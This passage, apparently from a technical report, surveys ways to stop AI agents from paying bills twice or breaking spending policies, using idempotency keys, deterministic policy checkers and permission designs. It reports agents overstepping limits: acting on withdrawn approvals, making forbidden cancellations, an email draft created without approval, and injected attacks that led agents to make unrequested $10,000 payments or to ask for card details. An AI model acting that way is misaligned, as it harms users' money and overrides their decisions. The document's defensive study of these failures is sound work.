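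The Model Context Protocol has no standard idempotency key for tool calls. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. The protocol's July 2026 revision makes this gap more important. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses its connection before the result arrives must now issue the call again as a new request with a new request ID. That ID can't serve as an idempotency key, because it changes with every attempt. The household's payment tool therefore needs its own key argument, which the payment server passes to the bank. Li recommends a standard argument of this kind for every write that isn't safe to repeat.

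### Asking what happened

A bank statement lists only what has already taken effect, but a good status query about a single payment can show whether it is still in progress or has failed for good. If the payment is in progress, the client waits. If it has failed for good, the client may start a new one. "Not found" is harder to interpret because the request might still arrive, so the client may resend only with the original idempotency key and only while the bank still stores that key.

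The client also needs an identifier to look up what happened. In *Tasks*, Bansal and Chang (2025) proposed task IDs for the Model Context Protocol, which let a client query the state and result of a call for some time after it finishes. The protocol's July 2026 revision moved tasks into an optional extension in which the server can return a task handle without being asked for one. If the reply containing the handle is lost, the client can't query the task, and it can't recover the handle by listing tasks because the revision removed that operation. For payments, an identifier that the client creates before sending the request is safer. The household's unknown-outcome error already provides one, since its status address contains the idempotency key.

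When a service offers no status query, software can check for the intended effect directly. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that does this after an ambiguous error and returns true, false or unknown. It resends the request only if the result is false. The check has to be specific, because a search for any payment to the electricity company would also find earlier months' payments. The wrapper reduced duplicates in simulated tasks. Mansoor and colleagues say that only a small window for duplicates remains without idempotency keys, but the size of that window depends on how late a request can arrive. In LIMBO, Li tested a similar wrapper with three frontier models and found that it hardly changed their results, since they already checked before retrying.

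Some services avoid part of the problem by splitting a write into a reservation and a confirmation. A hotel may place a hold on a guest's card and take the money later. If the reply to the reservation goes missing, the worst result is an unused or duplicate hold, which ties up money until it expires. The confirmation refers to a specific reservation, so a service that accepts only one confirmation for each reservation can't take the money twice. The household needs a similar precaution in its own accounts, where the 80 euros should count towards the 150-euro daily limit until the client knows what happened to them.

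### Why a refund does not erase a double charge

*UndoBench* classifies effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. An agent can reverse a change to a setting by restoring the old value. It can compensate for a payment with a second transaction in the other direction. It can't recall an email that somebody has read.

A refund is compensation, and LIMBO counts a refunded duplicate as a duplicate because, in Li's words, "a refunded double charge was still charged". If the household pays 160 euros instead of 80, its account is 80 euros short until the refund arrives. Before then, a rent payment may bounce or the bank may charge an overdraft fee, and the refund covers neither. If the household paid by bank transfer, it may also have to persuade the electricity company to return the money.

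The refund is also a write, so it can time out or go wrong. An agent that resends it without protection might get two refunds and leave the bill unpaid. LIMBO's billing service prevents this by rejecting a second refund for the same charge. An agent might also refund a legitimate charge instead of the duplicate. LIMBO records this as separate damage. A refund therefore needs the reference of the exact payment, its own key and its own policy check.

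Compensation is most useful for operations with several steps. Suppose the owner lets the agent move money from savings before it pays a large bill. If the bank then rejects the payment, the agent can move the money back. Database researchers described this approach in 1987 and called it a "saga". Every step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps already completed.

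Idempotency keys on individual calls don't solve the problem when an operation consists of several changes. In four *UndoBench* workflows, a fault interrupted such an operation, and agents never recovered by resending the call, with or without a key. Checking the state first raised recovery to 26%, but all of those recoveries came from one cloud deployment, where the agent could see which part was finished and carry out the rest. In the other three workflows, the agent either couldn't see what was missing or had no permitted way to repair it. Sah and colleagues left compensating actions out of their main comparison because the services had no predefined ones, and they did not test a fault during compensation.

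In the household's case, the client should check whether it can cancel a payment before it asks for a refund. A bank may let it cancel a payment that is still in the queue, and if the cancellation is confirmed, the money never leaves the account. If both payments have gone through, the client stops paying that company, sends the owner both payment references, and lets them decide whether to ask for a refund or a credit on the next bill.

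## Checking an action against policy before it runs

Each time the agent calls `pay_bill`, and before the payment server contacts the bank, the household's enforcement point decides whether the payment should go out. This check is separate from the idempotency key, which keeps the bank from executing one payment twice.

It can't decide from the call alone. Paying the electricity company 80 euros is fine on most days, but not on a day when the agent has already spent 100 euros on its own. The check is therefore a function of three inputs:

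- **The proposed call**, meaning the tool and its arguments, such as the payee, amount and invoice.
- **The trusted state of the account**, such as the owner's payee list, limits and approvals, which the check reads from the systems that keep them.
- **The history** of earlier calls, including those whose outcome is still unknown.

The function doesn't use an AI model, so the same inputs always give the same answer and anyone can replay a decision later. When Sankar and colleagues replayed the logs from their tests of LeanGuard, their policy checker, they got the original answer for all 7,720 decisions.

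### The decision rule

LeanGuard works with three kinds of rules. A permit places an action in a class that the agent may carry out, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition blocks an action outright. Let P, R and F be the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to a call, and let c stand for the call together with the account state and history. LeanGuard's rule is then:

```text
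allow(c)  ⇔  some p in P holds for c
             and every r in R holds for c
             and no f in F holds for c
             and no relevant rule produced an error
```

The household's policy fits this form. It permits paying bills from payees on the owner's list. It requires that the owner has approved any payment above 100 euros and that payments without approval total at most 150 euros in any 24 hours. It prohibits payments above 500 euros.

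The 600-euro bill satisfies the permit if its sender is on the list, but the prohibition still blocks it, because a permit can't override a prohibition or an unmet requirement. A bill from an unlisted plumber is also blocked, even though no rule mentions plumbers, because any action that no permit covers is denied (default denial).

Default denial matters most for actions that nobody anticipated. Suppose an update to the payment server adds a tool for raising the daily limit. Under default denial, the agent can't use the tool until the owner permits it. If the default were to allow, the agent could use it until somebody noticed and wrote a rule against it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a checker in which a denial also overrides a permission, but whoever deploys it chooses what happens when no rule permits or denies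 an action.

The 220-euro boiler repair fails only the approval requirement. LeanGuard's function would return a denial, but the household's enforcement point returns a pending approval when only approval is missing, much like the engine in Cobo's *Policy engine*. The enforcement point has to test the other rules first, or the owner might approve a payment that it would then refuse.

Some rules depend on the order of events. LeanGuard's rules can refer to the previous relevant event, whether something has ever happened, and whether a condition has held continuously since an earlier event. The household could use these to require that the agent hasn't already paid this invoice, and that the owner hasn't withdrawn an approval since giving it. Rules can also be limited to events about one resource, so that an approval for the boiler repair doesn't apply to the electricity bill.

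### When a check breaks or lacks data

A check can crash, time out or find that a value is missing. A system that fails open then allows the action. LeanGuard, like the household's client, fails closed and blocks it. LeanGuard also distinguishes an error from the answer "false". Suppose a rule allows a payment unless the payee is on a list of known fraudsters, and the list doesn't load. Software that reads the failed lookup as "false" would treat the payee as not listed and let the payment through.

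Amazon uses Cedar, a language for writing access rules, to control agents' tool calls. Cedar rules can refer to a tool's arguments and to the access token that comes with the request, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Much like LeanGuard, Cedar denies by default and lets a prohibition override a permit, but it handles errors differently, ignoring any rule that produces one. This is safe when the rule is a permit, because the agent only loses a permission. When the rule is a prohibition, it no longer blocks the actions it was written to block.

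An account owner might permit payments to listed payees and separately forbid payments to companies less than a year old. If a listed company's founding date is missing and the prohibition produces an error, Cedar ignores the prohibition and the permit still applies. The owner can avoid this by putting the age requirement in the permit itself, so that it covers only listed companies at least a year old. An error then removes the permission.

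A deployed product can fail open in a way its users might not expect. Cobo's *Spend limits* explains that an owner can cap each transaction in US dollars, and the engine converts other currencies at current market prices. If no price is available for a currency, the engine skips the dollar cap, and the operation proceeds if the other rules allow it. An owner who relied on that cap alone would have no limit on transfers in that currency until the price returned. Setting the cap in the currency itself avoids this because it needs no conversion.

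Failing closed can also stop harmless calls. In one of LeanGuard's tests, a fault in the handling of price precision stopped 72 calls. In another, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Almost half of these were general shell commands, some of which may have been harmless.

### Why the agent's word is not evidence

The policy check must not rely on facts supplied by the agent. If `pay_bill` had an argument called `owner_approved`, a mistaken or manipulated model could set it to true without the owner's approval. LeanGuard instead reads the backend's records and its own log of earlier events.

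An approval in LeanGuard is a record tied to the exact action, its arguments, the state of the account and the details the user saw. It works once, and the user can revoke it. A user's approval of a 220-euro repair therefore can't cover a 240-euro repair or a second payment of 220 euros.

What a user says is sometimes poor evidence. In one task from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, a customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added checks that read the booking record. Agents handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

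Other facts exist only in the conversation, such as why a customer wants to cancel or whether they want to check a bag. FORGE's airline rules take these from the customer's messages. The same division suits the household, where the owner decides whether to pay for the boiler repair and the bank's records show whether the agent has already paid for it.

### Two payments and one limit

Suppose the agent has spent nothing so far today and submits two 80-euro payments at once, for the electricity and water bills. Whether they break the 150-euro limit depends on when the enforcement point records the spending.

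| Event | Spending recorded after payment | Amount reserved before dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the electricity bill | 0 + 80 = 80, allowed | 0 + 80 = 80, allowed, and 80 reserved |
| Check of the water bill, before the bank replies | 0 + 80 = 80, allowed | 80 + 80 = 160, refused |
| Money that leaves the account | 160 euros | 80 euros |

In the middle column, both checks do their arithmetic correctly but start from a total that is about to change. Programmers call this a race condition. To prevent it, the enforcement point has to compare and reserve in one indivisible step, for example while holding a lock on the running total. If it compared first and reserved a moment later, both payments could still pass. The test for each automatic payment becomes:

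```text
already paid + reserved + new payment ≤ 150 euros
```

If the bank confirms the payment, the reserved 80 euros become ordinary spending. If the payment has definitely failed, the enforcement point releases the money. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, follows a similar rule for its resource budgets. It releases a reservation only after confirmation that the operation never started. If the outcome stays ambiguous and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum amount.

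*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this race with budgets for AI usage rather than payments. Three callers shared a budget of 60 units, and each call cost 23. When the software checked the budget before a call and recorded the cost afterwards, all three calls went ahead in every one of the 30 trials, spending 69 units each time. When the software used a lock and reserved the cost before each call, spending never exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the race works, not how often it occurs in practice. But 11 entries in Khan's catalogue of budget problems in agent software follow the same pattern.

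The safe version also rejected calls that would have fit within the limit. The number of units a call would use wasn't known in advance, so the safe version reserved 31 for each call. Only one reservation fit within the 60-unit limit, although two calls would have used 46 units. A bill payment has a known amount, so the household can reserve exactly that.

Payment products differ in how strictly they apply such limits. Cobo states that its limits use atomic reservation, a single indivisible step like the household's, and that this rules out race conditions, but it gives no test results. For payment cards, Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes running totals as "best-effort", with a delay of up to 30 seconds. Two payments a few seconds apart might therefore both be approved even if together they exceed a daily limit. A tip or fee that a shop adds later can also take spending over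 the limit. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers single-use cards and lets a platform approve or decline every transaction in real time, so a platform that needs a strict limit could keep its own reservations.

Stripe's daily limits restart at midnight UTC, so an agent with a daily limit of 150 euros could spend that amount at 23:50 and again at 00:10. Cobo's window instead covers the 24 hours before each operation. The household's limit applies to any 24 hours, so it needs a rolling window like Cobo's.

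### Changes between the check and the payment

A correct check can also become outdated before the action runs. The owner might approve the boiler repair at noon, learn at 12:01 that the engineer never came, and withdraw the approval while the payment is waiting to go out. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In older examples, an attacker swaps a file after a program has checked it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that agents create more opportunities for this problem, because they read, reason and act in separate steps while many defences assume that nothing changes in between.

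Deployed products have had this problem. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, the product still accepted an approval after a relevant change. For example, if a user approved the command `sh ./script.sh` and someone then rewrote the script, OpenClaw would still run it. In the other 12, the product executed something the approval had never covered, such as a command with arguments the user hadn't seen.

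Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes. Five models worked on tasks with an instruction to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the simulated owner withdrew the approval or another condition stopped holding. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority:

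| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The totals for Fable 5 are smaller because its provider refused some requests. Agents could not discover some of the changes without a signal, so those failures aren't surprising. But their ordinary tools could reveal 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. A notice worked well for the stronger models, but the software has to deliver it in time, and most of those models made little use of the status tool.

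The more reliable remedy is to check again in the same indivisible step as the write. No unauthorised change went through on a version of the services that did this, which follows from the design because the services applied the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used to judge the results. The component that selects a valid approval added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

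The final check should cover the facts that the decision depends on. Many systems instead give each record a version number and refuse a write if the number has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) points out that harmless updates also change the number. If the engineer corrects a phone number on the invoice, a version check would stop the payment unnecessarily. Version checks can also miss a real problem. When the owner withdraws an approval, the invoice stays the same, so its version number still matches.

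Santos-Grueiro's rule also requires a single approval to meet every condition. Suppose the owner approves 220 euros for a boiler repair, and the engineer then replaces the invoice with one for an inspection at the same price. The owner approves the inspection too but later withdraws that approval, leaving only the repair approval valid. A careless check might accept the payment because one approval is still valid and another matches the current invoice, although no valid approval covers the inspection.

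A single database can check and write in one step, but the household's approvals and its money are in different systems. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation that names the exact action, works once and soon expires. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation as it writes. However, a reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval.

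The household's bank won't check the owner's policy, so the payment server can't fully close the short gap between its own check and the payment. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a related security design, acknowledges that its prototype assumes an indivisible final step, which real providers may not offer. The payment server should therefore repeat the check immediately before it sends the request. After that, the owner can only ask the bank to cancel the payment.

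### Where to put the check

A check inside the payment tool can use current account data and run in the same step as the write. It covers every program that uses the tool. However, each tool needs its own check, and a tool that pays bills may have no record of what the agent spends through a shopping tool. The owner also can't add rules to a tool that belongs to the bank.

A gateway between the agent and its tools can apply one policy to all of them and keep a shared total. Baracaldo recommends building such enforcement with hooks, fixed points at which software calls a separate policy module, as Linux has long done. FORGE similarly intercepts actions in the framework that runs the agent and in common networking libraries. Like a gateway, FORGE can't stop a network connection that the agent's code opens by a route it doesn't intercept.

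Cobo puts its check just before the component that signs transactions. A blockchain transfer needs a valid signature, so an agent that found a way around a gateway still couldn't move money without passing this check. But a transaction contains little context. The signing component may receive a destination and an amount but not the invoice, so it can't detect whether the agent is paying the same bill twice. It also can't block actions that need no signature, such as sending an email.

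The household can combine the advantages of a gateway and a signing component, because its payment server holds the only credential that can make payments. The policy check and the reservations belong on that server. The agent has no credential of its own, so it can't skip them by calling the bank directly. A limit at the bank would add protection if the payment server has a fault.

### Four checks for an airline agent

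Reddy and colleagues measured what happens when rules exist only in the prompt. The tools in τ²-bench's airline tasks accept almost any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for example, confirms that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the airline's written policy forbids the cancellation. When GPT-4o mini played the agent, 78% of its failures were silent, meaning that the booking database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Some of these failures may not have broken a rule, since an agent can also make a permitted change that the customer didn't want.

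The researchers then added four gates, short programs that check a proposed call against the database before the call runs. They block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hasn't read. When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

| Test | Successful runs without gates | Successful runs with gates |
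|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o mini, 250 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Same tasks with new random seeds, 750 runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2, 250 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Retail, 64 runs each | 62.5% | 57.8% |

Blocking forbidden actions helps an agent succeed because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. A forbidden cancellation makes that state permanently wrong, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to finish the task properly. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

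Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, and most of it was on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked a call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 was small enough to be chance. The repeat test is good evidence that the gain wasn't luck, but it used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had designed the gates for this airline's policy. They also didn't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of explaining the refusal.

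The result for GPT-5.2 is tentative because the plausible range for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points and nobody repeated the test. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs, so even a stronger model attempted forbidden changes.

The retail tasks served as a control because their tools already enforce many of the shop's rules, which left few violations for the gates to catch. A bug in one gate also blocked corrected requests that the shop's own tools would have accepted. With only eight tasks, the drop from 62.5% to 57.8% could be chance. Still, the result suggests that an extra check is worth adding only where the tool doesn't already apply the rule, since each check can introduce new faults.

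FORGE's results with stronger models fit this pattern. Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

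FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and airline task. The success rate in those 33 rose by 31 percentage points, which accounts for nearly all of the gain on airline tasks. Each check typically took less than a millisecond, and checking added less than 7% to the running time. Newer models may break fewer rules, leaving less for a checker to correct.

### Protection and its cost

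Sankar and colleagues took their customer-service tasks from the same benchmark, covering airline, retail and telecom work. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that its policy forbids, spread over 28 of 1,390 runs. With it, they carried out none, because LeanGuard is designed to let through only what its policy allows. The result therefore doesn't show whether the policy is complete. An AI model that checked the runs against the full written rules flagged 9.7% of the runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% of those with it, though some of its judgments were wrong.

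On average, this protection had little effect on task completion. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% when it explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect again varied by domain, with completion rising about 2.5 percentage points in both airline and telecom and falling 7.9 points in retail. One possible reason for the drop in retail is a LeanGuard rule that lets an agent modify an order only once. That rule is stricter than the shop's own policy and contributed to 158 refusals.

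The cost was much higher on DTap, a platform for testing attacks on agents. Its direct attacks give the agent malicious instructions, and its indirect attacks hide them in material the agent reads. LeanGuard ran in a read-only deployment, where agents could look up the customer's records and public information but had no authority to change anything.

| Domains | Legitimate tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded |
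|---|---|---|
| All seven | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |
| All except medicine | 60.2% → 24.3% | 59.9% → 2.5% |
| Telecom only | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |

The success rate of indirect attacks across all seven domains also fell, from 22.3% to 3.8%. But most of the tasks the agents could no longer complete needed a write, such as a booking or a trade, and the medical agents couldn't even register a patient. The same restrictions would prevent a bill-paying agent from paying bills. The telecom result is more encouraging because the agents stayed useful, but few legitimate tasks in that domain needed writes. The result doesn't show how many attacks would succeed if the policy also allowed the writes that ordinary customers need.

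LeanGuard also can't stop harm that requires no write. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the agent changed nothing through its tools but did harm through its messages, for example by giving a wrong bill amount or requesting card details under a false pretext. The household's agent could also mislead its owner by describing a forged invoice as genuine when it asks for approval. The approval request should therefore come from the payment server, not from the agent.

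A more precise policy can preserve more of an agent's usefulness. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies in FORGE on AgentDojo, another set of attack tests, which includes banking tasks. A GPT-4o agent whose only defense was a reminder of the user's request after each tool result completed 83.7% of legitimate tasks, and 14.1% of attacks on it succeeded. The stricter policy blocked consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text. It cut successful attacks to 0.6% but also cut completed legitimate tasks to 33.2%. The other policy checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its target came from. Under this policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of legitimate tasks.

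Every bill the household receives is text from an outsider, so the stricter policy would prevent the agent from paying any bill it had read. The more precise policy suits the household better. It lets the agent take the amount and the invoice number from the bill, within the owner's limits, but the payment server takes the account number from the owner's list.

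## Turning an owner's wishes and written rules into checks

The household's policy already consists of a payee list and limits in euros, but an owner is more likely to start with an instruction like "Pay my usual bills, and ask me if anything looks wrong." A relative who knew the household could follow that, but a program can't evaluate it until someone defines "usual". It could mean companies the household has paid before, bills that arrive every month, or amounts close to last month's. An annual insurance premium from a familiar company meets the first definition but not the second. "Looks wrong" is even harder to define, because the owner may recognise a problem only on seeing it.

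### Stating, translating and enforcing a policy

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own limits on agents. They also tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. Their survey separates three steps:

- **Specification** is how the user states the policy, for example in plain language, as a choice between fixed options, or as structured rules.
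- **Derivation** turns that statement into the policy the system uses. Ordinary code can do this, or an AI model can translate the user's words or predict a policy from the request.
- **Enforcement** detects violations while the agent works, through ordinary code, an AI model or a question to the user.

Strict enforcement can't correct a mistake made in translating a wish or rule into a check. If a model translates "usual" as "any company in the transaction history", the code will permit payments to an electricity company the household left two years ago.

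Of the 21 proposals, 12 reduce the work of stating a policy, 11 give the policy a formal structure, and 12 enforce it without leaving the decision to an AI model. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieves all three. However, they list FORGE, the policy checker from the previous section, under all three, so the gap may be smaller than they suggest. Only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

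The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and review by a model that users could barely control. Claude once created an email draft without asking, even under its "Needs approval" setting, and the researchers found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. These tests date from May and June 2026, and such products change quickly.

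### Rules that owners write themselves

Owners can choose the rules directly, which avoids having to translate their wishes into rules. Yan tested this in August 2026 with a simulated day of actions, which 34 people judged one by one. For the same day, another 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For a third group of 44, a model allowed eight actions itself and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested.

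| | Approve every action | Model review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setup |

People with their own rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, but they blocked fewer unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they often said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The "never" rules also stopped 11 of the 385 actions that the tasks required.

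The difference from the group that approved everything is fairly solid, but the difference from the model-review group could be chance. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers after random assignment ended, but the result was similar for the first 16 alone. Rule-writers may have approved so much because setting rules made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test this.

Broad categories are part of the problem. A rule for "spending money" covers both an airport ride the user requested and a lounge pass they didn't, so neither "never" nor "allow" can permit the ride and block the pass. Yet 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have stopped only unwanted actions. They could not have known this when they set the rule.

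If the household's owner chose "ask" for spending, every bill would produce a prompt. Rules about particular payees and amounts settle more decisions in advance, but they take more effort to write. ConLeash, the software presented in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), lets users build narrow rules gradually. Whenever an agent goes beyond what the user has allowed, the user can choose among permissions of different scope. For an email with an attachment, the user might permit only files from one folder, sent to one recipient. Later emails within that scope go out without a prompt, but an email to anyone else triggers a new one.

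In a study, 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with a conventional dialog, where a lasting permission covered everything the tool could do. ConLeash could then approve 41.9% of tool calls based on earlier choices.

Participants also typed limits in their own words, such as "only send emails to @acme.com addresses". A model translated each limit into fixed rules, and ConLeash enforced 45 of 48 correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. The rule language can't express time limits, so "allow for today" wouldn't work.

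On 984 scripted sessions, ConLeash let 98.3% of permitted calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded their permitted scope, as its designers defined it. Checking a call against the rules takes 8.2 milliseconds, but a model first takes 4.69 seconds to describe what the call reads, changes and sends.

This approach works well for the word "usual". When a new water company sends its first bill, the approval request could offer "this bill only" or "this company's bills up to 100 euros". Deciding with a real bill on the screen is easier for the owner than defining a usual bill in the abstract. The second option adds a payee to the list, so it should require a stronger check than a click, just as banks require strong authentication for changes to a trusted list.

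### Compiling a company's written policy

Companies often have a written policy already. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns such a document into fixed checks. It starts from the policy, the descriptions of the agent's tools, and a vocabulary of conditions that a person prepares for each line of business. Ordinary code evaluates each condition, such as "the cabin is basic economy". The compiler then works in four steps:

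1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A model matches each clause to a condition and to the tools it should govern. It does this five times.
3. A program compares the candidate rules with the tool descriptions, repairs or rejects those that can't work, and drops those without a majority across the five attempts.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

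The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` when the cabin is basic economy, and no model is involved in applying it.

The third step catches serious mistakes. A shop's policy told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of each conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never have used any tool. The program removed those two tools from the rule. It found similar structural faults in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules couldn't function.

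A rule can also run without error but enforce the opposite of the written policy. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The household can test new rules the same way, by running them on last year's payments before they take effect.

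On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, with the small open model Gemma 4 26B as the agent, the compiled rules reduced the share of writes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Violations were counted with a separate, handwritten set of rules, not by NOMOS itself. Many of the violations without the compiled rules were second changes made after a single "yes" from the customer. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the airline figure without the compiled rules is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

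Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% on retail tasks. Either change could be due to chance. The airline agent also became more consistent over repeated attempts, and that gain was clearer.

The cost in legitimate work varied far more in AgentDojo's attack tests. The benchmark has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each setting and compiled it:

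| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Most of these rules let an agent act only on people, accounts and links that the user has named. The banking rules also allow payees from the account's transaction history. A chat agent often has to open a link that a colleague posted, and these rules treat that the same as following an attacker's link.

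One legitimate banking task failed for the same reason. The user asked the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the payee's account number appeared only in that file. The household's payment server avoids this problem for listed companies by taking the account number from the owner's list.

The zero for banking also leaves out some bad payments. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment that the attack had requested, and the rules allowed it because the recipient was already in the transaction history. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. In one task where the user had only asked a question, the agent made four payments of $10,000. The rules forbade unrequested changes, but the code that checked for them counted any payment to a known payee as requested.

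If the household defined "usual" as "paid before", its policy would have the same weakness. An attacker could get onto such a list by sending the household a small payment. A list written by the owner is safer, and the policy should also require each payment to match an unpaid invoice.

Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with a hosted frontier model and had no usage charge with a model on the company's own hardware. Each check then takes about three microseconds. Yu and colleagues haven't released the compiler, so others can inspect the rules it produced but can't repeat the compilation.

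### A new policy for each task

Fixed rules have to anticipate every request a user might make. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developed mainly at Google, instead writes a policy for each request. Before the agent opens any email or bill, a separate model drafts and corrects the policy using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. Hostile text in a bill therefore can't influence the policy.

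The policy specifies which tool calls the agent may make, in what order and with what arguments. For "Pay my Acme invoice", it requires the agent to read the invoices first, fixes the payee as Acme, and accepts only an amount that appears in the invoice data. The model doesn't know the amount when it writes the policy, so it writes code that will compare the payment with the invoice once the agent has read it.

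Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my to-do list," depend partly on what a document says. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. If somebody has tampered with the list, that part of the policy will be wrong too. Ordinary code can't check some other conditions, such as whether an email summarises a report faithfully. For these, the policy can include a narrow yes-or-no question for a model to answer. A wrong "yes" lifts only that restriction.

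Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely, then looking for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the tool lists ruled out 32%. NOMOS's tests also counted an attack as failed when the agent ignored it, so its results aren't comparable with Sapien's.

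Agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy. In one case, a user asked to change a "standing order" for rent that the bank's data listed as a one-time payment, and Sapien blocked the change because a model answered too literally. Tiffany and colleagues also found that 11 of the 20 AgentDojo runs in which Sapien blocked a call ended in failure.

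The main drawback is the wait at the start. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds on average for AgentDojo's short tasks and 148 seconds for Toolathlon's. After that, a fixed check took less than a millisecond. A household that pays its bills once a week would hardly notice this delay.

Vague requests are a bigger difficulty. "Pay my usual bills" doesn't specify a company or an amount, and Sapien permits everything that fits an unclear request. It might accept any payee in the transaction history, so payments could again be diverted. "Pay this month's electricity, water and telephone bills" would produce a stricter policy. The 500-euro ceiling shouldn't depend on what a model infers from each request, so the household's fixed limits would also apply. A payment would run only if both policies allowed it.

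### Asking a model about each action

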